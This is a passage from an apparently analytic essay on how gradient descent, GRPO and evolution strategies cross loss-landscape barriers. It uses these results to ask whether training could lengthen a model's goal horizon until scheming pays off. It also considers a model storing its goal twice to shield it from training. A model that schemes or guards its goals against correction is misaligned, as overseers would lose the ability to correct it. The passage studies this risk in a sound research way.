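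Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, worked out what this does to the escape time. Near a minimum, they found, the noise is approximately the curvature divided by the batch size. In a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was as high as 0.999. With noise of this kind, the exponent in the escape time becomes

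$$\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{H_a}+\frac{1-s}{|H_b|}\right),$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the curvatures at the bottom and the top along the escape route, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

The curvatures are now inside the exponent, so much of the simple rule about width no longer holds. Doubling the landscape's width, as before, cuts the curvatures to a quarter, which raises an exponent of 10 to 40. The wait becomes about 40 trillion times as long, instead of four times. A wide barrier has gentle slopes, and the noise is weak where the slopes are gentle. SGD therefore struggles to cross wide barriers, as the population does, though for a different reason, and it still struggles with high ones, as the particle does.

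Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, added that the noise also shrinks as the loss falls. With a squared-error loss, each sample's gradient is the model's error on that sample multiplied by the gradient of the model's output. The noise therefore contains the squared errors, whose average is twice the loss. If the errors are uncorrelated with the output gradients, the noise near a minimum is

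$$\Sigma \approx \frac{2L}{B}H.$$

Escape then depends on the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the bottom, and the escape rate is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{top}}}{L_{\text{bottom}}}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac{n}{2}\right)},$$

where $h$ is the basin's curvature in the escape direction and $n$ is the number of directions with appreciable curvature. Suppose the whole exponent is $-10$. Climbing from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 then lengthens the wait about 1,000-fold, while climbing from 1.00 to 1.01, the same difference, lengthens it by about 10%. A barrier of a given height is much harder to cross for a model that already performs well. At a loss of exactly zero there is no noise and SGD never escapes, whereas the usual exponential formula gives a positive escape rate even there.

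Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden units that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds, since it is hard to tell when a network has crossed a barrier. The times followed a power law whose exponent matched the prediction for $n = 9$. They chose that value to fit the data, because the curvatures gave only a rough estimate of about ten.

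All these formulas treat training as continuous, but real steps have a finite size. In *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021) solved the step-by-step equations for a basin of curvature $k$. The variance of the weight is larger than the continuous theory predicts by a factor of $2/(2-\eta k)$, which is 2 when $\eta k = 1$ and 10 when $\eta k = 1.8$. When $\eta k$ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave the basin even without noise. They also ran an experiment that multiplied the whole loss by a constant. The continuous theory predicts that the escape rate divided by the curvature at the top of the barrier stays the same, but it rose with the constant. Their own formula had the right shape but needed a fitted constant to match the measured rates.

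Researchers also disagree about how often very large kicks occur. Umut Şimşekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradient noise has heavy tails. If so, a single very large kick could carry the weights across a barrier without a climb, and the barrier's width would matter more than its height. Xie and colleagues replied that this result came from pooling the noise of all the weights as if they followed one distribution. When they compared whole batches instead, the noise looked close to a bell curve for batches of more than 16 samples. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists escape by large jumps alongside the exponential and power-law results.

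More recent work has refined these results and questioned the idea that SGD has a temperature. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates Kramers rates between a sharp and a flat basin, and finds that noise favours the flat basin more when its strength varies by direction than when it is equal in all directions. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites a proof that the long-run distribution follows the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tested six SGD settings that one might expect to act as a temperature. None passed a standard physical test of whether random movement and the response to a push are in the proportion that a true temperature requires. Dong got a temperature that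 passed only after adding equal random noise to all the weights.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, estimated an effective temperature from how the loss and the spread of the weights changed together. They trained a small and a large version of an image classifier. The small one was underparameterized, meaning it had too few weights to fit all its training images, and its temperature stayed positive at every learning rate where they could measure it. The large one was overparameterized, with many more weights than it needed, and at low learning rates its temperature fell towards zero as training went on. It fell because a model that fits every sample perfectly has zero gradient on each one, so the gradient no longer varies between batches. Sadrtdinov and colleagues count many large foundation models as underparameterized, because their datasets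 are too big to memorise. Gradient noise may therefore persist throughout a language model's pretraining and then fade when developers fine-tune it on a small dataset.

### Noise can vanish on a plateau

If the noise had a constant temperature $T$, SGD would wander across a plateau of width $W$ in about $W^2/2T$ units of time. But the noise in a direction $d$ has variance

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{Var}_i\,(d\cdot\nabla \ell_i),$$

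where $\ell_i$ is the loss on sample $i$. If moving in that direction changes no sample's loss, every term is zero and so is the noise. Mori and colleagues conclude that SGD is frozen along such directions.

Mutation, by contrast, continues where fitness is flat. In a population of $N$, about $N\mu$ individuals per generation acquire a given neutral mutation, and each new mutant has a $1/N$ chance of taking over. One therefore takes over about every $1/\mu$ generations, whatever the population's size. This steady turnover lets populations explore neutral networks, and SGD has no equivalent where the loss on every sample is flat.

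The average loss can be flat while the loss on single samples is not, in which case gradient noise remains. In one of Dong's experiments, the model must predict whether the number of ones among several digits is odd or even. A feature that depends on only some of those digits is right half the time, so the average gradient neither strengthens nor weakens it. In any one batch, though, it is right slightly more or less often by chance, and the update moves it a little. Dong notes that only this noise moves such partial features.

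The same distinction applies to goal horizons. If lengthening the coin collector's horizon from ten minutes to eleven doesn't change how it plays, no attempt contains any information about the horizon, so neither the gradient nor its noise can change it. If the longer horizon does affect play, for instance by making the model take a detour that gains coins in some games and loses as many in others, noise could lengthen or shorten the horizon at random. SGD stays on the first kind of plateau indefinitely unless something else moves the weights, while the second kind only slows it down.

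### Equal rewards in reinforcement learning

A common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the noise vanish in more cases. For each task, the software samples a group of rollouts, meaning separate attempts by the same model. A rollout with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

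and the update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two of eight rollouts succeed and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn nothing, the successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about $-0.6$.

If all eight earn the same reward, each numerator is zero and so is the standard deviation. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that implementations then set the advantage to zero to avoid dividing by zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the tasks where this happens zero-variance prompts, and *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward contributes no gradient in these cases. Some developers add a separate penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. This penalty can still contribute a gradient, but it would tend to reverse a change in the horizon.

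Groups in which all rewards are equal are rare when a task is moderately difficult and common when it is very easy or very hard. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have equal rewards, compared with about 92% at a success rate of 99%.

Equally fit variants in a population still become more or less common by chance, whereas a GRPO group of eight rollouts with equal rewards leaves the weights unchanged, even if the rollouts are quite different. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, which not all reinforcement learning methods do. A simpler method that weights each rollout by its raw reward would make all eight slightly more likely if they all succeeded. Behaviors that happened to be common in the sample would then spread, much as neutral variants do in a small population.

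Chance can also spread a neutral habit in GRPO when rewards within a group differ for some other reason. Suppose the coin collector can pass a tree on the left or the right without affecting how many coins it finds. If it happens to pass on the left more often in its better rollouts, the update makes passing on the left more likely, and the next group may reverse this. This closely resembles genetic drift, but it works only on habits that show up in the rollouts, so a difference in goals that never changes what the model does gets no such random reinforcement.

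Developers regard groups with equal rewards as a waste of computation, so they have devised methods that resample such groups, predict and skip them, or compute an advantage from how uncertain the model was about each word (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). The last method produces an update even when every rollout in the group earns the same reward. *EP-GRPO* also cites a finding that the share of groups without a gradient varies drastically between tasks. So when developers train a model on many tasks at once, some tasks can keep changing the weights after others have stopped.

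### Other forces that move the weights

A defender of drift in neural networks can reply that nobody trains a large model on a single noiseless task. Wrong labels, weight decay and updates from other tasks all move weights in directions in which the loss on a given task is flat.

Wrong labels have this effect even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is the product $uv$ and the correct answer is 1. Every pair of weights with $uv = 1$ has zero loss, including $u = 2$, $v = 0.5$, and with correct labels SGD stays at whichever pair it reaches. Now let each label be wrong by 0.5, too high or too low at random. If the error on a sample is $r = uv - y$, where $y$ is the label, a step on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ changes $u$ by $-\eta r v$ and $v$ by $-\eta r u$. Working this through gives

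$$u^2 - v^2 \;\longrightarrow\; (1-\eta^2 r^2)\,(u^2 - v^2).$$

The sign of $r$ has dropped out, so the two weights become slightly more equal in size whichever way the label was wrong. At a learning rate of 0.01, the difference $u^2 - v^2$ halves in a little under 28,000 steps, while the product stays near 1. The weights do move along the zero-loss curve, but they move steadily toward the point where $u = v$ and then stay near it.

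Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, derived a general form of this effect. SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss plus $\eta/4$ times the average squared size of its updates. Where the loss is flat, the second term dominates and pushes the weights towards regions where the updates are small. They tested this on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to reverse sequences of 16 symbols with 5% of the target symbols corrupted. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, whereas heating a particle makes it fluctuate more, as did raising the learning rate in a linear model. They warn that treating the learning rate as a temperature can be quite misleading.

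The two-weight model resembles representational drift in neuroscience, in which different cells come to respond to the same stimulus over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In the model, the weights change while the output stays the same. If another output depended on $u$ alone, it would fall from 2 to about 1 without affecting the loss. In principle, then, what a model would do after the episode could change while its scores stay constant. But the direction of the change would depend on which arrangement of weights makes the updates small, and there is no obvious reason why a longer horizon would make them small.

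At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1, typically to keep weights small. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that doesn't affect the loss on any sample halves in about 6,900 steps. Weight decay therefore tends to erase weights that training doesn't use, including any that would serve only to plan for the eleventh minute. It could favour a longer horizon only if a goal without a time limit needs smaller weights than a goal with one. This is a version of the argument that "coins over all time" is the simpler goal.

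Updates from other tasks are probably the most important of these forces in a large model, because they can be large and can point the same way for a long time. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, a weight moves about 100 times the length of one step if the directions are random, and 10,000 times that length if the direction is constant. A model that learns both the coin game and week-long projects may use some of the same weights for both. The resulting changes look like drift if we consider only the coin game, but a biologist would classify them as a side effect of selection on another trait, as with feathers that first kept animals warm. Side effects can move a model across a plateau much faster than drift can, but they can just as easily shorten the horizon, for example if most of the other tasks are brief. The step-by-step story can rely on them only if training on some task favours weights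 that also lengthen the horizon, and keeps doing so until the horizon is long enough for scheming to be advantageous.

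## Direct comparisons of evolution and gradient descent

Some simple forms of evolution provably become equivalent to gradient descent when each mutation is small enough. But the proofs rely on conditions that exclude most of what helps a population cross a fitness valley, so we can't conclude from them that facts about fitness valleys carry over directly to neural networks.

### Evolution with very small mutations

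Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a way to train a network without computing gradients. Each step adds an independent random number with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight. The mutated network replaces the old one if the loss falls, or with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta L}$ if the loss rises by $\Delta L$.

A small mutation $\epsilon$ changes the loss by about $\epsilon\cdot\nabla L$. If the procedure kept every mutation, they would cancel out on average. Because it rejects some of the uphill ones, and rejects steeper ones more often, the mutations it keeps lean slightly downhill. The average movement per step is

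$$-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla L,$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. The random movement around this average is equally strong in every direction, so this form of evolution has a true temperature, $1/\beta$, which ordinary SGD lacks. If the procedure never accepts a higher loss, the average movement still points downhill, but very small mutations can no longer cross a barrier.

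Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine curve. Single runs of evolution scattered around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. A deeper network with 7,489 weights behaved similarly. With larger mutations, evolution no longer matched gradient descent, although the networks could still learn until the mutations became too large.

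The procedure mutates a single network, so it has no population. The argument extends to a population if every mutation either spreads to all members or disappears before the next one arises. It also extends to populations with recombination if mutations circulating at the same time don't change each other's effects on fitness. But that condition rules out valleys. In the RNA example, two changes are each harmful alone but harmless together. If their effects were additive, both together would be worse than either alone. Very small mutations do have additive effects, because any smooth landscape is a straight slope over a short enough distance. The small-mutation limit therefore excludes both large jumps across a valley and lineages that survive inside one until the right second mutation arrives.

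The noise in SGD also differs from random mutation. Suppose each training sample pushes two weights by $az$ and $bz$, where $z$ varies between samples and averages zero. SGD then always moves the weights in the ratio $a$ to $b$, whereas independent mutations move them separately. The two processes also differ in how step length depends on the steepness of the slope.

A defender of the equivalence can reply that a more realistic model of evolution would have correlated changes too, since a varying environment can favour two genes together, and that practical optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, also depart from plain SGD. This reply is fair if the question is which way the search moves on average. But almost any unbiased search that uses nearby scores will follow the gradient on average, because close to the current weights only the gradient distinguishes one direction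 from another. The time needed to cross a barrier depends on the noise and the step size, which the defender treats as details.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, proves a similar limit for a search that tries $N$ random updates and keeps the best. As $N$ grows and the updates shrink, the chosen update approaches the gradient step. Getting close to the gradient takes an unrealistic number of tries, because in 100 dimensions the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of it is about 1 in $10^{31}$. But 20 tries per step were enough to train a network with 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. A search doesn't need the steepest direction if many others also help. About half of all random directions improved the untrained network, but none of those sampled improved the fully trained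 one.

### Two modules that must match

Some obstacles block evolution by random mutation but don't slow gradient descent. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same module, and its output becomes useless if the copies differ. A model might store its goal twice in this way to try to protect it from training. A random mutation would almost never change both copies identically, so selection would remove nearly every mutant.

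In the simplest version, each module is a single number, $a$ or $b$. Their average should be 1, and any difference between them carries a heavy penalty:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-1\right)^2 + 50\,(a-b)^2.$$

Both modules start at 0, where the loss is 0.5. Changing $a$ alone to 0.1 raises the loss to about 0.95, but changing both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.405. If every mutation is this size and affects only one module, the population faces a fitness valley.

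At the starting point, the slope is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for both $a$ and $b$, so gradient descent raises them by the same amount and they stay equal all the way to 1. The penalty never applies, however large it is. This works for any smooth rule that passes matching values through unchanged. Under such a rule, moving both modules together changes the output, so the gradient can't be zero.

(The step size still matters. At a learning rate of 0.005, gradient descent removes any small mismatch in one step, but above 0.01 each step makes a mismatch larger. Noise that affects the two copies differently could then tear them apart.)

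The example is consistent with the small-mutation proofs, because a mutation that raises $a$ alone by less than about 0.01 lowers the loss. A population with mutations this small could keep lowering the loss by changing $a$ a little, then $b$, and so on. The valley exists only for larger mutations. Genes often cannot mutate by a smaller amount, since one nucleotide cannot partly change into another, while a weight can change by almost any amount.

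Carlsmith doubted that the gradient could reflect the benefit of an abrupt change in goals that requires many weights to move together. The matched modules suggest that coordination itself is not an obstacle, because one gradient step can move a billion weights together. But gradient descent favours a joint movement only if the first small part of it already raises the reward. For example, if a slightly longer horizon doesn't increase the coin collector's reward, moving a thousand weights together towards that horizon won't increase it either.

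### Search that accepts worse states

Computer scientists call a search elitist if it never gives up the best solution it has found. Oliveto and colleagues proved that an elitist search takes about $n^\ell$ attempts to cross a valley in strings of $n$ binary digits if the nearest point that is at least as good lies $\ell$ digits away. A search that uses the same acceptance rule as Whitelam and colleagues takes roughly

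$$n\,e^{\alpha d}$$

attempts, where $d$ is the valley's depth and $1/\alpha$ is the temperature. With 1,000 digits, a distance of five and a depth of three times the temperature, the elitist search needs about $10^{15}$ attempts. The other needs somewhere between 7,000 and 55,000, ignoring constant factors.

For the search that accepts worse states, the proof requires each uphill step to be clearly more likely than the reverse step, so $\alpha d$ has to be larger in a longer valley. The time to cross the valley therefore also grows exponentially with its length, but each extra digit multiplies the time by a modest constant instead of by $n$.

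Oliveto and colleagues also considered a row of valleys in which each peak is higher than the last. Crossing ten of them takes about ten times as long as crossing one, whereas crossing a single valley ten times as deep takes exponentially longer. A model could therefore extend its goal horizon much more easily through a series of small setbacks than through one large one, but only if each setback led to a higher reward than before. If the objection from small steps is right, this condition is not met.

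In these proofs, every string off the chosen path is so bad that the search cannot go around the valley. On other problems, accepting worse solutions helps much less. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020), which studies searches that discard all parents in every generation, reports that convincing examples of a benefit are hard to find. In one standard example, many neighbours of the local peak lead straight up to the best solution, so a single step down is enough. In another, climbing from almost anywhere in the valley leads back to the old peak, so discarding the current solution helps little.

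Populations can do better than elitist search if selection lets them occupy the peak and the valley at the same time. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Dang and Lehre, 2026) describes deceptive problems on which every elitist search needs exponential time in the worst case. Suitably tuned non-elitist populations solve some of these problems in polynomial time. The problems have sparse false peaks, which a random mutation is unlikely to hit, and dense valleys, in which many small mutations lead to states at least as good.

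One successful evolutionary algorithm repeatedly picks three members of its population at random and lets the best of them reproduce. *Escaping local optima with non elitist evolutionary algorithms* explains that this can keep a small group on the local peak while the rest of the population explores the valley. SGD is also non-elitist, since it never checks whether an update helped, but it keeps no group on the peak in case exploration fails.

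### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies are training methods that borrow the idea of a population but use it mainly to estimate a slope. Each iteration makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the weights of copy $i$, and measures its reward. After rescaling the rewards to scores $Z_i$ that average zero, it updates the original weights by

$$\theta \longrightarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

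where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. It then deletes all the copies. No copy survives long enough to acquire a second mutation, so evolution strategies cannot tunnel through a valley as a biological population does.

But they can smooth out narrow valleys, because they climb the average reward over a cloud of nearby models. In one dimension, averaging shrinks a wave in the reward landscape to 0.7% of its height if its wavelength is $2\sigma$, but only to 82% if its wavelength is $10\sigma$. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference from gradient descent disappears when $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of weights $d$ grows. The update then approaches the ordinary gradient, even for many reward functions with jumps elsewhere in the landscape. The proof describes what happens as $d$ grows, so it gives no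 exact cutoff for a particular model.

According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), estimating the gradient for a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights this way takes about a million copies before the total sampling error is as small as the gradient itself. Sarkar and colleagues made such numbers practical by giving the noise in each matrix a simple structure, which adds about 0.4% to the sampling variance in this example. They trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a different type of network trained by SGD.

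Fine-tuning an existing language model takes far fewer copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 on models with up to eight billion weights. (They cite encouraging results that Such and colleagues got in 2017 from a mutation-only genetic algorithm on networks with up to about four million weights.) The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best version trained with GRPO reached 32.5%. The advantage was much smaller for some models. One with a billion weights reached 16.8% with evolution strategies and 14.5% with GRPO.

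Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a smaller gap between evolution strategies and GRPO on a newer model with four billion weights. After 300 iterations on Countdown, evolution strategies reached 78.6%, against 74.5% for GRPO. On maths problems they reached 74.0% against 68.8%, and on chemistry questions 76.5% against 74.9%. The large gap in the earlier experiment may therefore be due more to those models and settings than to a general difference between the two methods.

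The changes to the weights differed much more than the scores. After training on Countdown, the evolution-strategies model had moved 87 times as far from the original weights as the GRPO model. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk in directions that barely affect the task. If the updates were pure noise, the squared distance after $T$ iterations would be

$$\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

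With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, four billion weights, 100 iterations and 30 copies), this predicts a distance of 86.6, and they measured 87.3. After 400 iterations over four tasks, it predicts 173.2, and they measured 173.0, so nearly all the movement was drift.

Unlike SGD, evolution strategies keep changing weights where the loss on every sample is flat. As long as the perturbed copies of the model earn different rewards for some reason, the update also changes weights that did not affect those rewards, much as a neutral mutation can spread because its carrier also has a useful one. An evolution strategy could therefore move a goal horizon across a plateau where SGD would be stuck.

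However, the drift in any particular direction is very slow. The typical movement along one chosen direction is $\alpha\sqrt{T/N}$, which is less than 0.003 after 400 iterations. Drifting a distance of 1 in that direction, about as far as GRPO moved in total on Countdown, would take around 53 million iterations.

Many small movements together can still change behaviour outside the current task. Training on maths with evolution strategies shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats (a unit used here for the difference between probability distributions), compared with only 0.01 for GRPO. These shifts varied a lot between runs. Over four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, but evolution strategies did better on an instruction-following test. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic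 Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports lost abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replies that this result comes from one model, one small training set and one held-out test, so overfitting may explain it.

Hoy and colleagues then checked for a valley between the two solutions by mixing their weights in different proportions. Accuracy never fell sharply, although the two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. The team tested only three mixtures, so they could have missed a narrow valley but not a broad one. The two methods had apparently reached different parts of the same region of good models without needing to cross a valley.

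### Selection and recombination among whole models

Developers can also add selection to gradient descent. In population-based training, several models train in parallel, and at intervals copies of the best replace the worst, often with slightly changed settings such as the learning rate. One model can enter a valley while another keeps the old score, but a model that hasn't crossed the valley by the next comparison is likely to be replaced.

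The number of models limits the benefit. Twenty independent runs reduce the expected wait for the first crossing to about a twentieth. For the earlier example of a barrier 10 times the temperature, the wait falls from 14 million steps to 700,000. For a barrier 20 times the temperature, it is still about 15 billion steps. A biological population of a million benefits far more from its size, and its members take far fewer resources to produce than language models.

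Model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models, is the closest common equivalent of recombination. Suppose two models start from the same weights $w$ and training changes them to $w+a$ and $w+b$. Averaging gives $w+\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)$, which contains half of each change. Adding both changes to the original weights gives $w+a+b$, much as a child can inherit one mutation from each parent. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) stresses that the shared start is important, because networks trained from different starting weights may represent the same feature in different units, and averaging would then mix unrelated features.

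Merging could cross a valley in one step if $a$ and $b$ were each harmful alone and useful together. But developers rarely have a reason to keep a model that has only $a$ or only $b$. They usually merge models that each do well at something, so training has already rewarded both parts. Merging a coin collector with a model trained on year-long projects might lengthen the collector's horizon, but only because other training had already produced the longer horizon. Developers also merge only a few models, and only occasionally, while sexual populations recombine in every generation.

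Kucharavy and colleagues doubt that evolutionary search needs such mixing, because the improving updates they sampled were nearly perpendicular to each other. But the gains from small updates add up whatever the angle between them. Averaging twenty perpendicular updates of equal length and equal benefit gives the same benefit as any one of them, while moving the weights less than a quarter as far. The objection is stronger for large updates, whose effects can interfere.

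Selection among whole models probably happens most often when developers choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They may judge checkpoints by a different standard from the reward used in training. If the coin collector trains on ten-minute games but its developers release whichever version does best over a month of real use, their choice can favour a longer horizon even though the gradient is flat.

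The strength of this selection depends on how much the checkpoints' horizons differ. If the horizons vary at random and the developers' test measures them perfectly, the best of 20 independent checkpoints will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. The gains will be smaller if the test is less accurate. If gradient training has left all the horizons the same, selection has no effect. Checkpoints from a single run also tend to resemble each other, which weakens selection. The effect can build up if developers start each round of training from the previous winner, but a company might do this a few dozen times while SGD makes millions of updates.

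Choosing checkpoints can also make valleys harder to cross. When a model's scores drop, developers may go back to an earlier copy and continue from there. This protects them from failed runs, but it makes training a partly elitist search, because it also discards models that would have improved after getting worse.

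## Measurements of loss landscapes in large networks

A barrier can hold up training only if there is no way around it. Biologists can check this for the RNA pair because only two letters matter. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can list all the routes from one setting of them to another. Mathematicians have instead proved that very wide networks have no poor solutions from which every route leads uphill. Experimenters have searched for low-loss paths between trained networks and found them in most kinds of network they have tried, though training does not necessarily follow these paths.

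### How a third weight can remove a barrier

Take again the model whose output is the product $uv$ of two weights and whose correct answer is 1, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2.$$

Two of its perfect solutions are $u=v=1$ and $u=v=-1$. On the straight line between them, the loss rises to a peak of 0.5 at the midpoint, where both weights and the output are 0. In the whole plane the midpoint is a saddle, because the loss falls towards both solutions but rises if $u$ and $v$ move in opposite directions. Every path in the plane from one solution to the other still has to climb to a loss of 0.5, because $u$ has to change sign somewhere, and when $u$ is 0 the output is 0 whatever $v$ is.

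Now add a third weight $w$ that goes straight to the output, which becomes $uv+w$. The model can then move from one solution to the other at zero loss, as long as $w$ makes up the difference at every point:

$$w = 1-uv.$$

Halfway along, $u$ and $v$ are 0 and $w$ is 1. The loss still climbs to 0.5 on the old route, where $w$ stays at 0. But at that route's midpoint, increasing $w$ even slightly now lowers the loss, so gradient descent would not get stuck there.

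A point is a minimum only if the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, and each added weight adds a direction in which it might. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, all of them would curve up about once in 1,000 cases with 10 weights and once in $10^{30}$ with 100. Real networks do not meet these assumptions, and training does not stop at random points. Still, *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews measurements in which some directions often do curve downwards, which fits the claim that saddles outnumber minima in high dimensions. In the same measurements, most directions have almost no curvature, while a few curve strongly upwards. A large network therefore probably has fewer traps than a drawing in two or three dimensions suggests, but it has a great deal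 of nearly flat ground, where the gradient gives little guidance.

### What the theorems on wide networks prove

Between 2018 and 2021, mathematicians worked out how wide a network must be before it has no traps at all. A trap here is a region that contains no best solution and that no path can leave without a rise in loss. (The papers call this a spurious or bad valley, but it is a low basin, not a stretch of poor intermediates as in biology.)

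*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proved that if a network's single hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training samples, some path leads from any starting weights to a best solution without the loss ever rising. Roughly, that many neurons can respond differently enough to each sample that the output weights alone can fit any set of answers. The loss is a convex function of the output weights, so they can be moved to the best fit without the loss rising along the way.

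*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) extended this to deep networks in which one hidden layer has at least $N$ neurons for $N$ samples and the layers after it get steadily narrower. If the first hidden layer has $2N$ neurons, all the best solutions also lie in one connected region. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the $2N$ requirement to $N+1$ and showed that $N$ neurons can be too few in a network with one hidden layer.

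The proof uses a single spare neuron to rebuild a whole layer without changing any of the network's outputs. With $N$ samples, at most $N$ neurons can respond in independent ways, so in a layer of $N+1$ at least one neuron's responses are a combination of the others'. The other neurons can gradually take over its contribution to the output. Its input weights can then change freely, and it can become a copy of any other neuron. That neuron's contribution can then move to the copy, which frees that neuron in turn. Repeating these steps rebuilds the layer one neuron at a time. With only $N$ neurons there may be no spare one, and even exchanging two neurons can then require a rise in loss.

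Such a region of equally good weights resembles a neutral network of genotypes, except that nothing like mutation keeps the weights moving through it.

Real training is far from meeting these conditions. For a language model that trains on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the theorems would require a layer of around a billion neurons, but real layers have thousands. The theorems also assume that the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as it is for prediction errors on fixed data. In the coin game, the average reward is generally not convex in this way, and the data change with the model's behaviour.

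Venturi and colleagues also proved that, for most common types of neuron and any width, some distribution of data creates traps with arbitrarily high walls. This does not contradict the positive result, because a continuous distribution has infinitely many possible samples, which is always more than the number of neurons. These distributions are worst cases, however. For ordinary data and a random start, they found that a path along which the loss never rises very probably leads close to the best possible loss, and that the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the width.

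### How to measure a barrier and get around it

Since the theorems do not cover networks of realistic width, researchers measure barriers directly. They mix the weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of two trained networks in varying proportions and record how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two end values:

$$B = \max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B\big)-(1-t)L(\theta_A)-tL(\theta_B)\Big].$$

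If the two networks have losses of 3.4 and 3.6 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 3.9, the barrier is at least 0.4. A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, so a barrier of 0.4 means that the worst mixture typically gives the correct token about a third less probability than the original networks.

Two networks may be connected by a curved path of low loss even when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues, and separately Felix Draxler and colleagues, found such paths between independently trained image classifiers. Researchers call this mode connectivity. In the simplest version of Garipov's method, the path has two straight segments, which join the networks' weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, through a third point $\theta_C$. The software repeatedly picks a random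 point on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves $\theta_C$ to lower that loss. After enough steps, the loss may be low along the whole path. Draxler's method starts with the straight line and bends it by gradually adding intermediate points and lowering the loss at each.

In the three-weight model, the barrier on the straight line between the two solutions is 0.5. Adding a single bend at $u=v=0$, $w=1$ lowers it to about 0.03. It doesn't reach zero because two straight segments can only approximate the curved surface of perfect solutions.

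Straight low-loss lines are rarer. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) explains that they usually appear only if the two networks shared the early part of their training or if someone has matched up their neurons. Otherwise, averaging the two networks, as in model merging, mixes unrelated features, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Ten neurons have 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers use algorithms to reorder one network's neurons until they resemble the other's.

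Whether matching removes the barrier depends on the networks' width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that barriers between pairs of image classifiers stayed large after matching, both at standard width and at twice that width. Earlier experiments had removed the barrier only in networks 16 to 32 times as wide as usual. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the matched partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, before accuracy fell again towards the middle. Moving in a random direction brought no such gain.

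### Paths between language models and other networks

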